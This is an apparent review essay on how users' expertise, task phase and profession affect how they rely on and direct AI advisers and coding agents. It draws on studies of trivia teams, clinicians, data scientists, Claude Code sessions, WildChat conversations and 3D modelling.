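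An experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues suggests that people who consider themselves experts come to reject AI advice partly because they receive it so often. Participants who rated their financial expertise highly accepted less and less advice as the decisions went on, even though the advice was always sound and nobody told them whether they or the AI had been right. The decline was slower when the AI gave advice on only some decisions. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's view with one's own, which confident people are spared when the AI gives no advice. People who find the decision itself difficult get no such relief, because they then have to make it without help. An exploratory analysis also suggested that self-rated experts were more accurate when the AI advised them selectively.

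Users may therefore also want different defaults for how often an AI offers advice. A tool that always gives advice could tire confident users, and one that often withholds it could put off users who lack confidence, though the evidence for the second effect is weaker.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (May 2026) examined how skilled people decide when to take AI advice, using a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI agents. On the questions that tested how they used advice, each team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw suggestions from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and chose a final answer.

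The teams failed to adopt a correct AI suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities, and the AI misled them in 1.7%. Both rates are far below the roughly 35% that Chanda and colleagues found among physicians. The studies may count opportunities differently, but the players also had practice, team-mates to argue with and immediate feedback. Their error rate on these questions fell from 28% to 18% as they played.

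Under-reliance was much higher when a team was wrong and one of its two AI teammates agreed with it. In those cases, the team missed the other AI's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this, apparently because they were too sure of their first answer. The AI's confidence scores helped little, since choosing the more confident side when human and AI disagreed worked about as well as chance. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question did help, making teams 12% more likely to give up a wrong answer.

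This qualifies the case for making people answer first. Committing to an answer protects them from wrong AI advice, but it can also lead them to defend their own mistakes. The tournament had no AI-first condition or novice teams, so it can't show how much answering first or expertise mattered.

Teams could also mute an AI teammate on other questions, where it would otherwise answer without asking them. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting the AI than they would have by leaving it on. The exception was a strong team that muted its AI too readily. On average, these experts were good at deciding when to mute the AI, which offers some support for giving skilled users that control. However, 73% of their decisions to mute came later than ideal.

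Clinical studies suggest that the type of task can matter as much as the type of person. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed four studies of medical diagnosis, with more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians, from trainees to sub-specialists. They distinguish agreement with an AI from its influence, meaning its capacity to change a person's decision or their confidence in it. For example, two radiologists might both agree with the AI on 81% of scans, even though one reached nearly all those answers alone and the other changed her mind on half of them.

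Agreement in the four studies was as high as 81%, but influence varied widely and was greatest for X-rays. In the MRI study, clinicians tended to keep their first answer even when it was wrong and the AI was right. In those cases, the odds that they kept their answer were about seven times the odds that they switched to the AI's. Campagner and colleagues conclude that designers should fit the AI to the user's expertise and habits of reliance. Their MRI result also shows why designers should measure those habits first. A warning to double-check the AI could do more harm than good for these clinicians, as it could for Ben in the earlier example.

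## How skill changes the way people direct generative tools and agents

A physician who sees an AI's diagnosis can accept or reject it. Someone who gives an agent a whole project also has to decide what to ask for, which choices to leave to the agent, how closely to watch it and when the result is good enough. Skill can affect all these decisions, and a bad early choice may be hard to spot in the finished work.

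### A task with a hidden flaw

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do the same data-science task with the same agent, GitHub Copilot running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers. Each had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, and they talked aloud as they worked. The company had previously given the task to job applicants, who had several days and no AI. The end product was a notebook, a document that combines code, results and commentary.

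The data described how employees spent their working time but didn't record who had left, so participants' instructions were to construct or simulate the missing information. When the researchers gave the agent the whole assignment in one prompt, it made up a rule for who counted as a leaver, based on certain columns of the data, and then trained a model to predict leavers from those same columns. This error, a form of label leakage, made the results meaningless. Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs already reveal the label, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

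Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent counts anyone who works more than ten hours a week outside office hours as having left:

| Employee | After-hours work per week | Agent's made-up label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 14 hours | Left | Left | Stayed |
| Tom | 12 hours | Left | Left | Left |
| Mei | 5 hours | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| Omar | 3 hours | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |

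A model given the hours as an input will soon learn the ten-hour rule, which the agent invented. The rule matches the label every time, so the notebook reports 100% accuracy. The model's predictions match what really happened half the time, but nobody can tell this from the notebook because the last column, which shows what really happened, isn't in the data.

In the researchers' own trials, the flawed models scored about 90% accuracy or higher. A careful analyst might distrust such a high figure and build the label from later weeks than those in the model's input data. She would also warn that any result from a simulated label is weak evidence about real departures.

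### Finishing and understanding

Ma and colleagues scored each notebook for completeness (whether it contained the required parts) and validity (whether it handled the missing label, leakage and testing soundly). They also scored how well participants understood their own work, including what the label consisted of, which features the model used and whether it had a leakage problem. They used a survey of data-science skills to divide the participants into eight experts and 12 novices.

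| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the full analysis and produced example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |

The novices' notebooks were on average 14.6 percentage points more complete. The experts' notebooks were slightly more valid, but a nine-point gap means little with so few people. The clearest difference was in average understanding, although three of the eight experts scored zero. No novice scored above 60%.

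The experts who understood little had left nearly everything to the agent. One gave the job to three subagents, which are agents that work under the main one. He chose not to look at their reasoning and ran out of time before he could review the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said. Knowing data science helped people understand the work well only if they looked at it.

Most participants, experts and novices alike, missed the hidden flaw. Fifteen trained a model, and 11 of their notebooks contained leakage (four of six by experts and seven of nine by novices). None of those 11 people noticed it. Only two participants, both data scientists, recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it. An employer who gave this task to an expert would still probably have received a meaningless model.

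Getting an AI to check the work didn't solve the problem either. Two novices tried this, one by having agents criticise each other and one by asking whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both produced complete notebooks, but neither discovered the leakage. The researchers also used a language model to help with grading, and had to correct 15 of its 160 scores, mostly because it had missed leakage.

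Five of the eight experts steered the agent through the implementation themselves, compared with one of the 12 novices. Experts also made up four of the five participants who started by exploring the data and breaking the task into steps. These five participants' notebooks were 18% complete on average, compared with 82% for the nine participants who started by pasting in the assignment.

Across the whole sample, participants who completed more of their notebooks tended to score lower on understanding. Participants in the upper half of the understanding scale completed 30% of their notebooks on average, compared with 76% for those in the lower half. Two designers completed their notebooks but scored zero on understanding, while a data scientist with a perfect understanding score completed 12.5%.

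Some of this trade-off may come from the design of the study. Participants had thirty minutes for a task that applicants had days to do, and an expert who starts by examining the data might well overtake the others in a longer session. People who had built less also had less to explain, because the researchers left out questions about parts that a participant hadn't reached. Participants also chose how much to delegate, so the results don't show that a novice who delegated less would have understood more. One designer spent the session asking the agent conceptual questions, finished with almost nothing built, and couldn't recall the specifics afterwards.

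The findings come from 20 people at one company doing one task with one agent, so Ma and colleagues treat them as hypotheses for larger studies to test. Their measure of expertise is also self-reported. A quarter of its items are about how often people use AI for data-science work, so it reflects some tool experience as well as domain expertise.

Still, many working programmers seem to recognise the trade-off. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, about half (51%) said they work without one when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Developers also said they do a task themselves when that is faster or easier (59%), or when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself (38%).

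### What people say about their own involvement

Developers who let users configure a tool assume that users can describe how they want to work. Before the session, Ma and colleagues asked participants to rate how much a person should be involved when agents help with their usual work, on a five-point scale from full agent autonomy to constant human involvement. Two researchers then used the same scale to rate what each participant did. Seven of the 12 novices had claimed more involvement than the researchers observed, and none had claimed less. Among the experts, three had claimed more and five less. One designer who described his work with agents as led by the human sent only two prompts during the session.

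The comparison is a little unfair, because the question was about people's usual work and the task was unfamiliar to many of them. But a setup question such as "How closely do you want to supervise?" would have the same problem. A novice could sincerely choose close supervision and then find that they don't know enough to supervise. Another designer felt uneasy about giving the agent work that she couldn't do herself, but saw no alternative.

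Participants' feelings afterwards were no better a guide to the quality of their notebooks. Those who had trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their notebooks and more satisfied with how they had used the agent, but their notebooks weren't measurably better. This strengthens the doubts about studies of presets and sliders that recorded only satisfaction and trust.

Participants also did two exercises without AI, in which they improved a flawed plan and criticised a flawed notebook. More than half caught most of the errors stated openly in the text. For example, 70% objected to a step that removed everyone who hadn't adopted the software under study. Almost nobody caught errors that required them to compare a claim with the evidence for it. The notebook reported correlations very close to zero, such as −0.005, and then discussed what a negative correlation would mean. All 20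 participants missed this error. A detail control that only lengthens the commentary might not help with errors like this. Showing each conclusion beside the number it rests on might help more, though the study didn't test that.

### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Twenty people are too few to show how common these patterns are. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, but it is based only on transcripts and automatic usage records.

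A language model read each transcript and rated the user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. The rating applied to the task, not the person's career, so the senior engineer would count as a beginner in Rust. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if she could say exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce and catch a case the script got wrong.

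In a typical novice session, each prompt led Claude to take about five actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and to write about 600 words. In a typical expert session, each prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap reflects differences in the work. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

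Sessions with higher expertise ratings also ended better. These figures compare sessions of the same kind of work, value, month and subject, by users with similar jobs:

| Outcome | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
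| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

A session counted as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's confirmation. Trouble meant clear signs that something had gone wrong, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. A session counted as abandoned if it failed without producing any code.

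Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. If expertise causes the difference, a working knowledge of the subject provides most of the benefit, and a tool's maker would gain more from helping novices than from distinguishing intermediate users from experts.

### Why the link with success may be inflated

The expertise rating and the outcome came from the same transcript, which creates a milder version of the problem in the attrition models. Two equally knowledgeable accountants might ask Claude for the same script and both get one that works. One types "run it on last month's accounts and check that the totals match", while the other opens the output and checks the totals herself. The first looks more expert because she asked for verification, and her transcript also shows that the script worked. The second may get a lower rating, and her session may not count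 as a verified success. With enough pairs like this, rated expertise would predict verified success even if knowledge made no difference.

The outcome of a session can also affect the rating of a user's skill. When a session goes badly, Claude may have to correct the user several times, which makes the user look like a novice. Someone whose script works on the first try has fewer chances to look confused.

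These problems probably don't account for the whole pattern, because partial success doesn't require firm evidence and it still rose from 77% to over 90%. But a model judged that from the transcript too, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the gap is real. Anthropic acknowledges that all its classifications depend on a model's reading of the transcript, and that it can't see whether people went on to use the code. A better test would measure expertise before the session, as Ma and colleagues did with their survey, and check the finished work separately.

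### Planning decisions and execution decisions

The two studies' findings on delegation seem to conflict. Experts tended to do more of the work themselves in the data-science task, but in Claude Code their prompts led to more than twice as much agent work as novices' prompts.

Part of the explanation is that the studies measured different things. Ma and colleagues rated how much of the decision-making a person kept over a whole session, while Anthropic counted what the agent did between one prompt and the next. Anthropic also had a model list the important decisions in each session and attribute each to the user or Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, while execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of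 the execution decisions.

An expert can therefore keep control of the plan and still hand over much of the work. In the attrition task, she might write, "Use the first eight weeks to predict the next four, keep a fifth of the employees aside for testing, and compare the result with a simple baseline." She has settled three questions of method, and the agent might take a dozen actions to carry out her instructions. A novice who writes "build a model of who will leave" hands the agent those decisions as well as all the coding.

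Familiarity with the work may also matter. One hands-on data scientist in the study by Ma and colleagues said he looks only at summaries in his daily work but starts more manually when a dataset is new to him. The study assigned participants a project, whereas many Claude Code users were presumably working on projects they knew. The same expert could reasonably supervise closely in the study and loosely in Claude Code.

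Novices' prompts set off shorter runs of work than experts' prompts do. This is puzzling if novices leave more of the planning to the agent, because in Anthropic's data Claude took the most actions per prompt, about 16, when it made most of the planning decisions, and only about eight when the user kept control of execution. Perhaps novices ask for smaller things, or write requests so vague that the agent soon has to stop and ask what they mean. In the data-science study, novices had a detailed assignment to paste in, which would have prevented that vagueness.

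The published figures aren't enough to settle this. Anthropic's main report gives the planning and execution shares for all sessions combined, not by level of expertise, and Ma and colleagues don't report actions per prompt. Researchers would need to measure both the shares and the actions per prompt in the same sessions, and to measure expertise separately.

A single "autonomy" setting combines how much an agent does without stopping with who chooses the method. An expert might want an agent to edit 20 files without stopping but to ask before it changes the method. A novice might need the agent to point out that there is a choice of method. Counting approvals or interruptions doesn't show who is making the plan, and these counts also change with tool experience.

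### Failures that leave no trace in the conversation

People can also become skilled at working with AI itself, whatever they know about the subject. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied this skill, which is closer to AI literacy than to domain expertise. They used WildChat, a public collection of anonymised chats from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. They sampled 1,000 English conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025. For the main analysis, they removed two large groups of unusual conversations, one built around a viral template for image prompts and the other from a gaming chat group. This left 20,969 conversations.

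Language models did the labelling:

1. One model rated each user's fluency as minimal, low, moderate or high. Refining a request over several turns counted in the user's favour, and passively accepting answers counted against them.
2. Three models separately tagged signs of how the conversation was going, such as a frustrated user or an AI that indirectly refused a request.
3. A final model used those tags to decide whether anything had failed, and whether the failure was visible, invisible or a mixture.

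A failure was invisible if something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of it. For example, the AI might confidently give a wrong date that the user accepts, or answer a slightly different question from the one the user meant. In another common pattern, the user leaves without getting what they needed.

| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
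| Share of those failures that were invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Invisible failures per 100 conversations | 21 | 14 |
| Average task complexity (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The most fluent users had more failures, at least partly because they attempted harder tasks. After Potts and Sudhof adjusted for task complexity and conversation length, greater fluency was associated with more success. Fluent users also signaled far more often that something had gone wrong, which gave them a chance to correct it.

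The contrast is smaller in the third row, which is calculated from the first two. A much smaller share of the most fluent users' failures were invisible, but these users had more failures in total. They still had about 14 invisible failures per 100 conversations, compared with 21 for the least fluent. Their tasks were also more complex, so each invisible failure might have mattered more.

The method also builds in some of the difference. Questioning and refining answers raises a user's fluency rating and also makes a failure visible. Failures are classed as visible or invisible from the transcript alone, so a user who spots a wrong answer, says nothing and looks it up elsewhere is counted as having had an invisible failure. The figures therefore show that fluent users object more often, but they are weaker evidence that fluent users detect more errors.

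Invisible failures are a problem for anyone who judges a tool by user complaints. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Potts and Sudhof found that 79% of failures in a larger sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations were invisible, 12% were visible and the rest were mixed. A company that adjusts its default in response to complaints will hear mostly about visible failures, and so disproportionately from its more fluent users. The backlash over Claude Code's effort setting fits that pattern, since it came largely from developers and heavy users. Beginners may have had just as much trouble with the setting without saying so.

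The WildChat conversations involved models that are now old. To see whether the results still hold, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the conversations that had a single user message. The newer models failed much less often, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. The drop in failures is informative, but the high share of invisible failures was almost inevitable, because the users never saw the new answers and so couldn't object to them.

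### Different standards for "good enough"

People also stop at different points because they want different things from the result. In *I Just Need GPT to Refine My Prompts*, Gautam, Bhatia and Chilana (2026) observed 14 casual users with little or no 3D modelling experience and 12 professionals. Each participant used an AI tool, either Meshy or Spline, to make a glass-topped table from a written description, a lamp from a sketch, and an object of their own.

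The professionals wrote longer prompts, averaging 83 words to casual users' 35, and specified dimensions and how the parts should connect. Casual users mostly judged a model by whether it looked like the object they had in mind. If it did, they often considered it ready for a 3D printer. Professionals checked the geometry for holes, thin supports and other faults that could spoil a print, and none considered the unedited models ready for production. Three tried to repair the AI's model in other software. The other nine built their own from scratch, at most taking ideas from the AI's version.

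A casual user who accepts a rough 3D model may be making a sensible choice or a mistake. A person who wants a picture of a cupcake to show a friend loses nothing if the model's surface has a hole. A person who plans to print the cupcake may waste an afternoon and a reel of plastic. Both might call the model good enough, but the first has a lower standard, while the second has the same standard as a professional but can't see that the model doesn't meet it.

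The study doesn't report whether the models printed successfully, so it can't show how often each of these happened. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the difference between the groups. For the final task, Gautam and colleagues asked casual users for something simple, fun or useful to print, but asked professionals for a model with a potential professional use. The groups would probably have applied different standards even if their skills had been equal. The tools also charge credits for each attempt, and some participants settled for an imperfect result to save credits.

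A more controlled experiment separated skill in giving instructions from skill in choosing among results. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional artists with 49 lay people with similar education and language backgrounds. Each participant wrote prompts of up to 30 words for an image generator, first to copy four pictures as closely as possible and then to produce images as different as possible from four others. After each prompt, they picked the best of four versions. Software scored each image's similarity to the original, with 1 meaning identical.

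The artists did slightly better on both tasks. Their copies scored about 0.03 closer to the originals, and their deliberately different images about 0.02 further away. The artists were no better than lay people at picking the best of the four versions, but the versions were usually too alike for this to show that the two groups judge images equally well. The experiment is evidence that artists give better instructions, but it leaves open whether they have stricter standards.

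A language model could match that skill at giving instructions. When Eisenmann and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same tasks, its prompts did about as well as the artists' in copying images and better than both groups' in producing different ones. A few of the casual users in the 3D study were already having ChatGPT write their prompts. If AI can write beginners' instructions, they may still be at a disadvantage mostly in judging the results. Better prompts would make those results look more convincing but wouldn't teach beginners to spot flaws such as a hole in the mesh.

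Gautam and colleagues propose two modes for 3D tools, a concept mode for quick, plausible-looking models and a production mode that warns about holes, thin walls and other printing faults. Both presets are named after the job, so users wouldn't have to rate their own skill. But a casual user with a printer might choose the concept mode because it is easier, and never see the warnings. It would be safer to run the printability check whenever someone exports a model for printing, in either mode.

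## How much depends on the task phase and the profession

The concept and production modes that Gautam and colleagues propose for 3D tools could serve two kinds of user, or equally one professional who sketches ideas in the morning and prepares a model for the printer after lunch. A profile that labels this professional a novice or an expert would give them the wrong settings for part of the day, even if the label is accurate overall.

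### Knowing what to do next

For *Grounded Copilot* (2022), Barke, James and Polikarpova watched 20 programmers use an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. They distinguish two ways of using it. In acceleration, the programmer already knows what to write next and the tool saves typing. In exploration, the programmer isn't sure how to proceed and uses the tool to find options.

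A suggestion that helps in one mode can get in the way in the other. One programmer who was accelerating got a 16-line suggestion and dismissed it after four seconds with "Oh God, no." Others felt compelled to read long suggestions and lost their train of thought. Three participants had turned Copilot off before the study because its constant suggestions distracted them. When programmers were exploring, they wrote requests in plain English, opened a pane that showed up to ten alternatives, and combined pieces from several. They also read the code more carefully and spent more time in the documentation.

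The same person often switched between accelerating and exploring. Four participants had to generate a well-known number sequence in Rust and then plot it with a Python library they didn't know well. All four accelerated through the first half, and those who reached the second had to explore. Across the study, participants spent about 249 minutes exploring and 105 accelerating.

Skill made a difference too, since people who used a language professionally spent more of their time accelerating. But in the two tasks that relied on unfamiliar libraries, all eight participants mostly explored, including three who used one of the tasks' languages professionally. Barke and colleagues changed the tasks as the study went on and didn't assign them at random, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the difference came from the task and how much from the person.

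They recommend that a tool offer only short, high-confidence suggestions to someone who is accelerating, and help someone who is exploring compare and test alternatives. Today's agents write whole features instead of completing lines of code, but the distinction probably still matters for how much they should explain and how often they should interrupt.

### Using AI early or late

*Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varied when people got AI help. The study asked 60 people for as many ideas as possible to support a health claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half could use it only after writing at least three ideas of their own.

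People who started with the AI produced 3.9 ideas on average, compared with 5.6 for those who started alone, a difference just short of significance (p = .063). Their ideas also overlapped more with the AI's (0.90 against 0.65 on the researchers' similarity score), and they felt less ownership of the result. The study's design explains some of the difference in overlap, because those who started alone wrote their first three ideas before they could see any of the AI's. They also spent about two minutes longer on the task. The researchers did not score the quality of the ideas.

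A larger experiment suggests that the best time to bring in AI depends on how much time there is. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to play a city councillor whose town has contaminated water. The company responsible offers a settlement, and the councillor has to write an essay recommending whether to accept it, using seven documents of varying relevance and reliability. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. They could use a chatbot that had all the documents during the first third of that time, throughout, during the last third, or not at all. An essay earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements about how far to trust them, and lost points for errors, repetition and invented facts. These are the average scores:

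| When the AI was available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the AI from the start, while those given 30 minutes scored higher if they began without it. This reversal is statistically significant (p < .001), but none of the individual differences at 30 minutes is. At 10 minutes, having the AI from the start was significantly better than getting it late, but not significantly better than never having it.

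People who started with the AI seem to have gained little from the extra time. With 30 minutes instead of 10, those who got the AI late added an average of 1.8 arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them, while those who had it from the start added 0.3 at most. With 30 minutes, people who had the AI throughout also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

Late access had a separate benefit. Among people with 30 minutes, those who got the AI at the end wrote about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. The gap between the number of arguments for and against the settlement averaged 3.4 with late access and 4.4 without AI. Eight of the 48 people in the late group had written only arguments against the settlement before they got the chatbot, and they then added an average of 2.2 in favour. This suggests that AI can help in the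 review phase, when a person has a position and needs to find its flaws.

Early AI help probably does little harm when a person needs to look something up, but more when they need to think something through. The programmers were mostly looking for things that somebody already knew, such as the right command for drawing a histogram, while the essay writers had to form a judgement and the people in the health task had to think of ideas. This difference may explain why these results seem to conflict with the advice to give people more AI help while they explore. Even the programmers, though, tended to assume that the first suggestion in the list was the best.

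The two timing experiments provide evidence about when to start using AI in a task. Neither compared novices with experts or varied how much detail the AI gave. The evidence on response length comes mainly from the studies of programmers.

### When the AI assists, decides or directs

The right setting also depends on what a workplace uses the AI for. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 people who used AI at work: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management or in jobs directed by scheduling software. They found that the AI played three roles, each requiring a different kind of explanation.

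| AI's role | Example | What workers needed from an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Software flags a possible problem on a scan, and the physician decides | A way to check the output against their own judgement |
| Arbiter | A system refuses a loan, and a banker tells the customer | Reasons and next steps to pass on to the customer |
| Manager | A system assigns shifts and stations | The rules behind the assignments, and patterns over time |

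A loan officer may understand lending very well and still find a confidence score useless, because the customer wants to know what to change before applying again. One banker said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Lee and colleagues point out that bankers had to answer for decisions they hadn't made and often couldn't correct. An "expert" setting that shortened the explanation would make those decisions even harder to answer for.

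Differences in expertise came up mainly where the AI was an assistant. Experts already had a view of the case, so they wanted brief signals that would quickly support or challenge it. More detail would only slow them down. Trainees needed a fuller rationale because they were still learning how to reason through a case. One physician recalled that the tools had been too opaque to help her during training, so she learned to use them only after developing her judgement in other ways.

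*The AI-DEC* (2024), a paper on the design sessions that followed the interviews, describes how one of the radiologists designed a separate explanation for each group. For experts, he chose a list of alternative diagnoses with rankings and measurements, to appear only on request. For trainees, he chose text and diagrams showing the causes behind the output, measurements and examples. These would appear after every output, and trainees could ask follow-up questions.

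Only his expert version lists what else the finding might be. The trainee version would give a fuller case for a single answer, much like the one-sided explanations that made lay people more deferential in the dermatology experiments. Adding the alternatives might reduce the risk of deference. Nobody tested either design, and the evidence about trainees' needs comes from people who were already working as physicians.

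The study also can't separate the effect of the AI's role from that of the profession, because every AI assistant was in healthcare and every AI arbiter was in finance. A hospital system that refused to authorise treatments might leave physicians with the same problem the bankers had.

Developers may also misjudge what workers want. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about AI for 171 workplace tasks. Workers wanted systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical, while developers emphasised politeness, strictness and imagination. Both groups wanted personalised systems.

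### Specialists, non-specialists and clients

A physician can be an expert in one task and close to a novice in another. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared radiologists with physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but with less training. The 222 physicians saw X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of which came with marks showing where the problem was on the image.

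The marks raised the internal and emergency physicians' accuracy by 5.66% (p = .042) and the radiologists' by 3.41%, though the latter increase was not significant (p = .120). Gaube and colleagues didn't report a test of whether the two effects differed, so these results don't establish that marks help only non-specialists. On the hardest case, the marks seemed to help radiologists a good deal as well. All the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether marks would also have led physicians to accept wrong advice.

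In a smaller study of lung cancer, specialists and non-specialists both benefited from AI support. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* describes how ten specialists and ten non-specialists predicted whether patients' disease would be controlled, first alone and then with an AI's prediction and explanation. The specialists' sensitivity, the share of positive cases they identified, rose from 0.68 to 0.83, and the non-specialists' rose from 0.77 to 0.90. Everyone saw the AI's output second, so some of the gain may have come from looking at each case twice.

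Clients' reactions can also differ between professions. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 people imagine they were patients and watch a video of a technician performing an ultrasound scan for blood clots. The technician worked without AI, asked an AI for help, or had an AI that monitored the scan automatically. The researchers compared the ratings with those of 157 people in an earlier study of academic advising. In both fields, mistakes lowered people's opinion of the professional, even when the AI corrected them. The way AI was involved affected perceived expertise differently in the two fields. In the medical study, people rated the technician as more expert when the AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked without AI or asked it for help.

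A technician who worries about looking incompetent might therefore avoid a help button that an academic adviser would happily use. But Kim and colleagues measured clients' opinions, not how professionals behaved or how well they relied on the AI. The advising study was also interactive, while the medical one used a video, so profession may not explain the whole difference.

### Does AI narrow or widen skill gaps?

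Studies disagree on whether AI helps beginners or experienced people more, and *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises results on each side. If AI mostly helps beginners, a maker might reasonably design its default settings for them. If it mostly helps experienced people, beginners may need a different kind of support.

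Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. With it, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novice and lower-skilled agents improved by 30–34%, while the most experienced agents' productivity barely changed.

More recently, Daniotti and colleagues studied over 160,000 software developers and found the opposite pattern, with gains concentrated among experienced developers and little sign of benefit for those early in their careers. Yet less experienced programmers adopted the tools more often, according to a preprint of that research, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025). In a field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, AI business advice helped those who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly.

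*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (Tao An, 2025) proposes that task complexity explains the disagreement. On routine work, such as a standard customer reply, AI lifts novices towards a level that experts have already reached, so the gap narrows. On complex work, somebody has to direct the AI and judge its output. Experts can do this, but novices can't tell a good answer from a plausible mistake, so the gap widens. An presents this as a hypothesis, based on a review of other research and informal observation of some 10 to 20 colleagues, and ran no experiment.

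In a useful test, Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a demanding business problem. Participants had to read an email from their boss, work out from several sources what had gone wrong, and write a reply proposing a solution.

The researchers randomly assigned who could use an AI assistant. People with more education outscored those with less by 0.548 standard deviations without the assistant and by 0.139 with it, a gap about three-quarters smaller. Everyone also answered follow-up questions without AI. Among people who had used the assistant, those with more education still scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on these questions.

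This counts against the idea that complexity alone decides. One could reply that the task needed no specialist knowledge, and that education isn't the same as expertise. But then what matters is whether a novice can recognise a good answer, which is different from how complex the task is. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of earlier trials, similarly concludes that ambiguity matters more than complexity. Gains were most consistent on structured tasks, and gaps were more likely to persist or widen on tasks that were ambiguous or called for judgement.

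Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, offer a different explanation. In their model, workers have different skills at different tasks, and do each task themselves or hand it to the technology. As the technology improves, inequality often falls and then rises. In an invented example, Rosa scores 8 at drafting and 4 at judgement, while Jim scores 3 and 7. The AI can only draft, and each of them uses it when it drafts better than they do.

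| AI's drafting score | Rosa's total | Jim's total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 13 | 16 | 3 |

A study done when the AI scored 5 would show that it closes gaps, and a later study would show that it opens them, even with the same job and people. Jim also overtakes Rosa, because judgement is now the only skill that separates them. Something similar may be happening in system administration. In *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), one administrator estimated that AI may complete "60 to 70%" of a task, but said the remaining adjustments still take expertise.

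Whether novices or experts benefit more from AI can also depend on the outcome measured. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) reviews one study in which AI did most to encourage people without management experience or advanced business education to start companies, and another in which it raised funding most for founders with more expertise. AI could therefore narrow the gap between novices and experts in starting companies while widening it in how well those companies do.

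These studies suggest that a good answer may be enough for novices on a structured task, but that they also need help judging the answer on an ambiguous one. None of the studies compared settings, so they can't show which default would suit novices or experts.

### One engineer, one afternoon

Suppose the senior engineer who knows Java but not Rust has an afternoon to build a small Rust service that fetches prices from a supplier. Nobody has tested the following sequence of settings as a whole, and most of the evidence for it comes from other kinds of work.

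At one o'clock she is in the exploring phase and has to decide what the service should do when the supplier's server stops responding. She has years of experience with design questions like this. She turns suggestions off for ten minutes and writes down two approaches, then asks the AI for three more, with the drawbacks of each, to compare side by side. The experiments by Qin and colleagues and by Zhi and colleagues support thinking before asking the AI, and the programmers' use of multiple suggestions supports comparing several approaches. If she had only ten minutes before a meeting, she would probably do better to ask the AI at once.

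**Producing.** By two o'clock she has settled the plan, and much of the code follows a pattern she has written many times in Java. She now wants short suggestions, no commentary and few interruptions, as the accelerating programmers did. Then the Rust compiler rejects a line for a reason she doesn't understand. For that line she is a novice who is exploring again, and she needs a full explanation with an example she can run. A "novice" profile would provide that, but it would also have given her explanations she didn't need for the past hour.

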